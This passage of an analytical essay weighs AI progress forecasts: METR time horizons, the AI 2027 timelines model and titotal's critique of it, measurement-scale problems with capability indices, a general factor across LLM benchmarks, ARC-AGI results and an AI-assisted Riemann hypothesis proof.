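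Witkin, replying to a reader at Transformer, denied that this is independent support, because annotators guessed many of the human times in the other fields, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and companies train heavily for all of them. These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. But the growth could be spurious in every field only if several fields with different tasks had similar distortions, so the study is still some evidence that the growth is real, though weaker evidence that it has recently sped up. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on several measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

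Reinforcement learning is also a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that companies had made fast progress by increasing the share of their training compute spent on reinforcement learning, which had started small. Once that share became large, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute, so the author expected doubling times to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend and AI's help with AI research to speed it up.

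Past horizons don't show which effect will be larger. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the version 1.1 results. All four fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, partly because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. The forecast of 22 months assumes that the recent doubling time will hold for another 6.2 doublings.

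### When half the time isn't good enough

Few employers would give a year-long project to a worker with a 50% chance of finishing it. METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so requiring 80% success delays the forecast by about eight months at the recent pace.

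The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 that extends this to higher success rates. Ord supposed that an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

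A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. This would make sense if a long task is a chain of small steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. The table applies Ord's formula to a 27-hour horizon and compares it with METR's curve for a β of 1.

| Required success rate | Ord's model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
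| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

On either curve, raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon about ten times shorter. Recovering that factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. To have a 99% chance of completing a work-year task under Ord's model, an AI would need a 50% horizon of about 69 work-years. Reaching that from 27 hours would take 12.3 doublings, or 44 months at 3.6 months per doubling and about seven years at seven months per doubling.

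This standard is too strict for many jobs. METR's own testers succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, though their failures often had little to do with ability. A mistake also matters less if someone can check the work and ask the AI to try again. High reliability is most important when checking is difficult or a single failure does serious harm.

METR's results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, are also evidence against the simplest form of Ord's model. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of this length carried the same risk of a random error, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance on each attempt and would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Its failures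 seem to depend mostly on the task. This makes AI more useful than a 50% success rate suggests if people can tell in advance which tasks it can do, but retrying the other tasks won't help much.

Nobody can yet check these predictions for very high success rates. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so even its 80% horizon depends partly on how the model does on much harder tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are off by about a factor of ten. According to METR's note on limitations, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

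## The timelines model behind AI 2027 and its critics

Soon after METR introduced its time horizons, the *AI 2027* team used them to forecast when AI would take over programming inside AI companies. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first superhuman coder will arrive, the milestone that Agent-3 reaches in the story. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers. The definition covers only coding, so the AI doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

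Their program draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates when a superhuman coder would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the spread of the resulting dates. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied inputs, as did the forecasting company FutureSearch for the second of two methods.

### Two routes to a date

The first method extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder.

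| Input | Central value | 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgment |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 to 4,000 hours | Judgment |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | METR's trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgment |
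| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Judgment |

The horizons are measured in working time. Lifland thought that AI could automate large coding projects once it could do tasks that take the best programmers six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidy and its testers are less expert. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each.

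But Lifland gave steady doubling only a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

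| Remaining gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. Lifland trusted this method more because it makes the difference between benchmarks and real work explicit.

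Both methods then shorten the estimated time to a superhuman coder, because AI helps with the research along the way. In Lifland's central estimate, a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, compared with about 1.1 times at the start. AI doesn't speed up the half of progress that comes from compute, so overall progress when the superhuman coder arrives is (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast.

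| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% range for the second method running from December 2025 to beyond 2050. His final median was later than either model's because he thought whatever they left out was more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz praised the other forecasts but explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that his team had a different view of what AI companies would need to do to build a superhuman coder. Using the same method with less optimistic guesses about the gaps moved the forecast from 2028 to 2032.

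### A curve that reaches infinity

On the superexponential option, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and the twentieth less than three weeks. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the time horizon reaches Lifland's ten years in 37 months, instead of the 73 months it would take if the doubling time stayed constant. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029, even without AI speeding up research.

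The 45-month figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon. This was one of the main complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal pointed out that AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and the curve would still reach infinity on the same date. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching ten years would take 52 doublings. This would add more than 13 years if each doubling took 4.5 months, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user whom titotal credits made this change in the actual simulation, which also includes the other growth options, and the median moved only to 2035.

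The team replied in December 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The first doubling should take 5 months if AI started at 7.5 minutes, and about 16 years if it started at 15 nanoseconds.

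This answers the objection, since nobody meant the model to describe AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon. But the date still depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings get shorter. The table varies that rate and keeps the first doubling time at 4.5 months.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Ten-year horizon after | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | Never |
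| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

METR's data can support a first doubling time, at least roughly. The 10% was a guess.

### Why expect this curve?

Lifland and Jurkovic had offered several reasons for superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. Lifland withdrew one of them, which was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. That change would make progress look faster than it was, because the older models had been finished longer before their release dates.

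Another was METR's finding that horizons had grown faster since 2024. A few data points showing faster growth could equally reflect a one-time boost or a switch to a faster but steady pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that this was weak evidence and said they relied on more conceptual arguments.

The first of these is about skills. A programmer who can manage a year-long project already knows how to plan, divide up the work and notice mistakes, so they probably need few new skills for a two-year project. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may depend more on learning many separate facts. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are many tutorials for short tasks but very few for long ones. Neither side measured how much harder the longer tasks are, so both are relying on intuition.

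The second argument is that AI better than people at every coding task would have an infinite horizon. The original write-up raised this in a footnote but doubted it, because METR scores AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats people, and even very capable AI might fail more often as tasks get longer. titotal added that a person with a thousand years could accomplish an enormous amount, so it seemed unreasonable for horizons to become infinite.

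Lifland and Kokotajlo now accept the argument. They argue that because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, AI needs only to be able to do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, to have an infinite horizon. Its success rate could fall on longer tasks, as long as it levelled off above 80%. If AI reaches an infinite horizon with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

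That conclusion seems right, but it leaves open when the curve starts to bend. Doubling times could stay constant for years and shorten only near the end. Lifland and Kokotajlo find such a sudden change unlikely. But Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, while the April 2025 model applied it from 15 minutes. The original curve was therefore too fast even according to the argument for it. If doublings stay at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a week and only then begin to shorten, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 60 months instead of 37.

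Lifland later tested the 10% figure against his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without calculating what his answers implied. His estimates for jumps at the scale of hours and weeks implied that each doubling gets 7% easier, while those for weeks and years implied 30%. No single percentage fits both, but he kept the simple curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple. He told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and called this one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. His theory also predicts that AI's success rate will begin to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

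Even so, Lifland has raised his probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%. He gave the lower figure partly because other people disagreed with him. The arguments justify a high probability that horizons will eventually grow this way. But the forecast depends on the growth rate over the next few years, and the arguments give much less support to any particular value for that rate.

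### Running the model backwards

titotal ran the model backward, since a model of steady processes should also describe the recent past. The central superexponential curve was far from METR's historical results. The model also implied that AI's help made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that this help sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The cause was a bug in the code. The program estimated AI's help partway to a superhuman coder by taking the geometric mean of the multipliers at the start and the end, which halfway gives √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, the actual speed-up, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. The published code therefore greatly overestimated AI's help in the early stages. With Lifland's central values, a run that needs 40 months of progress at the 2024 pace takes about 21 months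 with the bug and about 26 with the formula he intended.

Correcting this delayed the time-horizon method's median by nine months. The superexponential curve then fit the past data much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed this largely to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. The steady curve fit the early data worse, as they had expected, because it extends a recent doubling time of 4.5 months back into years when horizons doubled about every seven months.

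They also argued that forecasters shouldn't put too much weight on fitting so few noisy measurements. That is reasonable, since a model can match past data and still forecast poorly. But the model's poor fit to past data was titotal's most useful criticism, because a simple check against that data would have exposed the bug before publication.

### What the write-up left unclear

The write-up includes a chart with an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI will match the best humans in 2026. titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used this curve. It used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

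titotal at first called this a falsehood but withdrew the word, because the ranges did appear in a table. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended adjusting the fit by judgment and conceded that they should have explained it better. They also basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and dropped it from their next model. titotal was right that a reader would have thought the forecast rested more on data than it did.

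The team made a worse mistake with a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland had drawn the curve as a rough illustration rather than generating it with the timelines model. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the team later discovered that a coding error had given the curve the wrong shape even for 15%. By then, Kokotajlo and Alexander had compared new AI systems with the curve and presented the match as evidence for their forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

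Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized. They noted that the real model's typical curve was lower in 2025, so using it would have made the new results look like even stronger support for short timelines. That may be true, but people can't test the model's forecast against new data if the published curve doesn't show that forecast.

### Missing error bars and rival curves

titotal also objected that two inputs had no uncertainty at all: the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% by which doublings get shorter. The first hardly matters, since halving it would move the forecast by five months at most. The second matters a great deal for any single run, as the table of rates shows. When Lifland later gave it a range, the median moved by only one month, presumably because faster and slower rates roughly canceled out. The omission therefore did more to make the forecast look too certain than to make it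 too early.

The last major objection was that very different curves fit METR's data. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, that looked almost identical over the historical period. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale. AI reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in mid-2026, late 2026, 2029, 2031, 2035 or never, depending on the curve.

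Lifland and Kokotajlo praised this section, saying it would have fit on their own blog. Both sides therefore agree that the data isn't enough to determine which curve is right, and that forecasters have to choose one by argument. Later analysis of METR's larger data set found the same problem. The model covers some of this uncertainty by including three kinds of growth, but it omits the possibility that horizons stop growing, as they do on titotal's last curve.

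### How much of 2027 was left

Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal's critique appeared, in response to comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. He dated the revision May 2025 and put it on the website in June. The largest change was modeling diminishing returns to research, so that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. This change alone pushed the time-horizon median later by 13 months.

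Another change made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons get longer, and moved the median by five months. titotal found this delayed speed-up bizarre, but it fits the argument from skills better than the original version did, because that argument is strongest for long tasks. The full revision moved Lifland's medians to February 2029 for the time-horizon method and March 2030 for the other.

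With the bug also fixed, the time-horizon median became November 2029, more than two years later than the one published in April. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained that 2027 was still a serious possibility. A 30% chance of something this important is serious, and their case didn't depend entirely on the disputed curve. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an earlier reply in which Lifland reported that the revised model still gave 2027 more than a 10% chance without any built-in superexponential growth. He hadn't fixed the bug by then, so that figure was probably somewhat high. They also said that many researchers at AI companies considered 2027 plausible, though those researchers have a stake in the question.

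But the team's defense supports "plausible" much better than any particular percentage. Two outside readers, neither with new evidence about AI, caused the estimate to fall by almost half. The team's next model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way.

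### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data before anyone made important decisions based on one. By that standard, the *AI 2027* model failed twice. titotal declined to offer an alternative, because any precise forecast would also be shaky and would make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

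Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people can't avoid betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a probability. Going to law school, for example, takes a large upfront investment whose benefits are spread over a career, so it makes less sense if AGI is close. They argued that the alternative to modeling is "vibes", and that vibes combined with a model are better than vibes alone.

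*The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical criticisms but makes a similar case. It argues that doing nothing is also a bet, and that AI governance may have no plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. A person who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Trying to do both could work badly on either timeline. This is a fair warning about titotal's advice, but the conclusion depends on how harmful it would be to plan for the wrong date, which a model of arrival dates doesn't estimate.

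Zvi thought titotal was holding forecasters to the standards of physics. He accepted several objections, including the need for more uncertainty, but thought they changed the likely dates rather than the basic picture. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. Zvi answered that the public exchange was peer review and had worked.

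Explicit models are worth building because they make mistakes and key assumptions easier to find, though this doesn't ensure that their dates are accurate. The critic titotal could trace the bad fit only because the team had published its code. Writing the model down also revealed that the date depends heavily on how quickly doubling times shrink, which a forecaster relying on intuition might never have noticed.

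Lifland never fully trusted those dates, and his own final median of 2030 was later than both models' results. The corrections moved both results closer to his median, but this doesn't prove that his judgment was better, since nobody yet knows the right answer and he chose most of the models' inputs. Still, a reader who took August 2027 from the first method got a date more than two years earlier than Lifland's median. In December 2025, eight months after publishing the forecast, the team added a prominent disclaimer that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

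## Whether general intelligence is a quantity that can be extrapolated

Lifland and titotal argued about which curve to draw through METR's data. Some critics doubt that any curve leads to general intelligence, for two independent reasons. First, nobody has a scale of intelligence on which equal distances mean equal gains, so the shape of a trend may come from the scale and not from the AI. Second, current methods might never produce general intelligence, however much companies develop them.

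### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. The years 1900 and 1950 are as far apart as 1950 and 2000, but the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000 in any useful sense, because people chose the calendar's starting point. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one bag weighs twice as much as another.

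Most claims about AI trends require more than a ranking of models. To say that progress has slowed is to compare the sizes of two gains, which requires an interval scale. "AI is improving exponentially" means that capability grows by the same factor each year, which requires a ratio scale. If a measure only ranks models, people can stretch or squeeze its axis in any way that keeps better models above worse ones, and so turn a straight line into an exponential curve or a plateau.

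Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the share of questions a model gets right, but someone who gets six out of ten on a math test isn't 50% better at math than someone who gets four. Lewis compares this to football, where sprint times are on a ratio scale and faster players tend to be better, but nobody thinks ability rises in proportion to running speed. The prediction error in scaling laws also has exact units, but nobody knows how to convert it into ability. Chess ratings mostly don't have this problem, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess.

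### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its units

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points to psychology, where researchers built statistical models that separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does something similar for AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind assumed that scores follow this formula:

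score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and less on harder ones. For example, one version of GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI puts at 142 on the index, scored 78% on a set of competition problems but 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

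If a benchmark has a slope of 1, a score of 27% means C − D is about −1, since σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and a score of 88% means it is about 2. Two models with these scores are therefore about three units apart. If the slope were 2, models with the same scores would be only about 1.5 units apart.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. This lets them compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and in the published index Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

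Lewis objects that the S-shaped curve determines the intervals on the scale. The arbitrary units are harmless, as they are in Celsius. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.4 units, while a rise from 88% to 98% is a gain of 1.9. The two gains would be equal if the researchers had assumed a straight line. They did try a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fit the data about as well as the curve. One version explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other 86.8%.

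Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend and worries more about the benchmarks' slopes. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is an example. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. In the formula, that rise equals about 6.6/a units, where a is the benchmark's slope. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, or 0.64 over 14 months, so Astra is on trend if a is about 10, but progress was twice as fast as the trend if a is 5.

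The program can estimate a from other scores only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis argues that without that assumption, the index gives only a ranking.

### The same models on two axes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that a model's index value predicts its time horizon fairly well. In minutes, the horizon is roughly

exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The table applies this to four models, using the paper's original units.

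| Model | Index value | Gain | Predicted horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

Progress looks steady on the index, where the three gains are about the same size, but explosive in minutes, where the last gain is 12 times the first. The models and their order are the same on both scales. The formula turns each addition to the index into a multiplication of the time horizon, so a steady rise of 0.55 units a year on the index means that the horizon doubles about every four months.

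Lewis doesn't think either axis is the right one. METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If time horizons were amounts of capability, the 426-minute gain between the two models would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that these measurements are noisy, but any steady exponential eventually produces the same odd result.

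Epoch AI describes its capabilities index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out as possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. The researchers suggested that sparse data on old models might have skewed the result, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller. Lewis has the simpler explanation that the distances between scores never measured anything real.

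The exponential growth in AI time horizons may even result from how long people take on harder tasks. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which fits how psychologists model the time people take to answer test questions. If the difficulty of the tasks an AI could do rose at a steady rate, its time horizon would then grow exponentially.

This matters for the apparent acceleration in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the index's growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. Lewis suspects that both accelerations reflect a change in the tests, in which case neither confirms the other. Around then, benchmark makers turned to mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning. These suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length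 before answering. METR's task set also shifts from very short tasks to longer ones at about the level of ability models had reached by then. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, though he calls this far from conclusive.

Another reason for caution is that the index's acceleration detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when run on simulated histories with no acceleration. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on another new set of tasks.

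### Why a threshold may be enough

Forecasters can reasonably reply that they want to know when AI will be able to do some particular thing, which doesn't require a true scale of intelligence.

By the conversion formula, the work-year horizon of 2,000 hours corresponds to an index value of 4.41, which is 1.76 above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the index would reach that value 3.2 years after GPT-5's release. Measured in hours, the target is 9.4 doublings away at about 4.1 months each, which also comes to 3.2 years. Changing the scale converts the curve and the threshold in the same way, so the date stays the same.

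A forecaster needs a trend that has been regular on some scale and a reason to expect it to continue. Equal intervals on that scale need not represent equal amounts of intelligence.

Lewis accepts in a footnote that extrapolating to a threshold is fine, but warns that the forecast's connection to the real world then depends entirely on that threshold. I think this is the right conclusion. By this standard, some forecasts are much stronger than others.

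Sarma and colleagues propose "AI completes multiweek software projects on its own" as one trigger, and people can check whether it has been met, which they can't do for "general intelligence". Even for the superhuman coder, a narrower concept, Lifland put the required time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) at ten years and Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

Claims about speed are harder to justify. Saying that AI improved twice as fast in 2026 as in 2023 requires comparing gains at different levels of intelligence, which takes an interval scale. The "progress multiplier" in *AI 2027* avoids this requirement because it compares two lengths of time, and time is on a ratio scale.

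### Is there one general ability?

A single capability number is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Models show this pattern more strongly than people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor, a single variable accounting for what the tests have in common, explained 66% of the variance in scores, compared with the 40% to 50% it usually explains in people.

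Later work supports this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but it also concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

A general factor doesn't have to come from a general ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI models similarly went from being bad at everything to being good at everything over time. Models also learn from overlapping data, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, so size probably accounts for some of the correlation between test scores in their sample.

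The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained just four models, so this is weak evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found some specialization, with Claude models doing better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

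Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. None of their tests measured spatial ability, and high scores might reflect learned knowledge more than intelligence. A general factor also describes differences between models, so a group of weak models can have one as easily as a strong group. The factor is a reason to expect the next model to do better on most of the usual benchmarks, but it gives much less reason to expect progress on abilities that those benchmarks leave out.

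### New puzzles

Even a perfect scale for intelligence would not answer the objection that current methods may never produce general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a general version of this objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell called it a fallacy to assume that success on narrow tasks is a first step toward general intelligence, and repeated the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke about a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. Extrapolating the monkey's height is a mistake even though height is on a ratio scale. But Mitchell doesn't name a task that current methods will never manage, so no result from 2026 can confirm or refute the warning.

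François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that the test taker hasn't seen before. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version, and Chollet wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't.

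AI systems have now mostly solved the later versions as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

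In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the gap between those scores as a reason to discount the higher one. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Memory has a large effect on these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old mathematical problem called the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly on these games until OpenAI turned on similar settings.

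But memory isn't a hint about the rules, and human players don't forget their reasoning between moves. The 99.9% is a fair result for the whole system, and it passes the limit that ARC-AGI-3 was built to test.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't conclude that AGI has arrived, and it says its tests must get harder as AI improves. That is reasonable, but it means no single test can show that AI has closed the gap with humans. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats another of Chollet's claims, that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. Nobody can test this claim, because that would require rerunning those years without OpenAI.

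It is also unclear what counts as the "current approach". *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around an open language model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Its agents write and test programs, and record confirmed and rejected rules in files. Frieder credits the combination of many such choices rather than any single one. Critics who said a language model alone wouldn't be enough can fairly point to these added components. But the forecasters' trends have never depended on a language model alone, and the ECI's trend already includes the arrival of reasoning models. A limit on one method ends the trend only if researchers fail to find the next method in time.

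### Long proofs

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used to argue in talks that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate. In his argument, as in Ord's model of long tasks, an error at any step can ruin the result, so the chance of success shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community confirmed the next day that it was correct. If errors compound with length, as LeCun argues, then at a rate of one fatal error per million lines,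 a proof that long would have about one chance in 36 million of being correct.

The argument fails here because the errors can be corrected. When the proof checker Lean rejects a bad step, Claude can try again. AI systems have passed this limit wherever a reliable checker exists, though the argument may still partly hold elsewhere.

The proof also came much earlier than most people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky considers it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This makes it better evidence than a problem someone picked out after AI had solved it.

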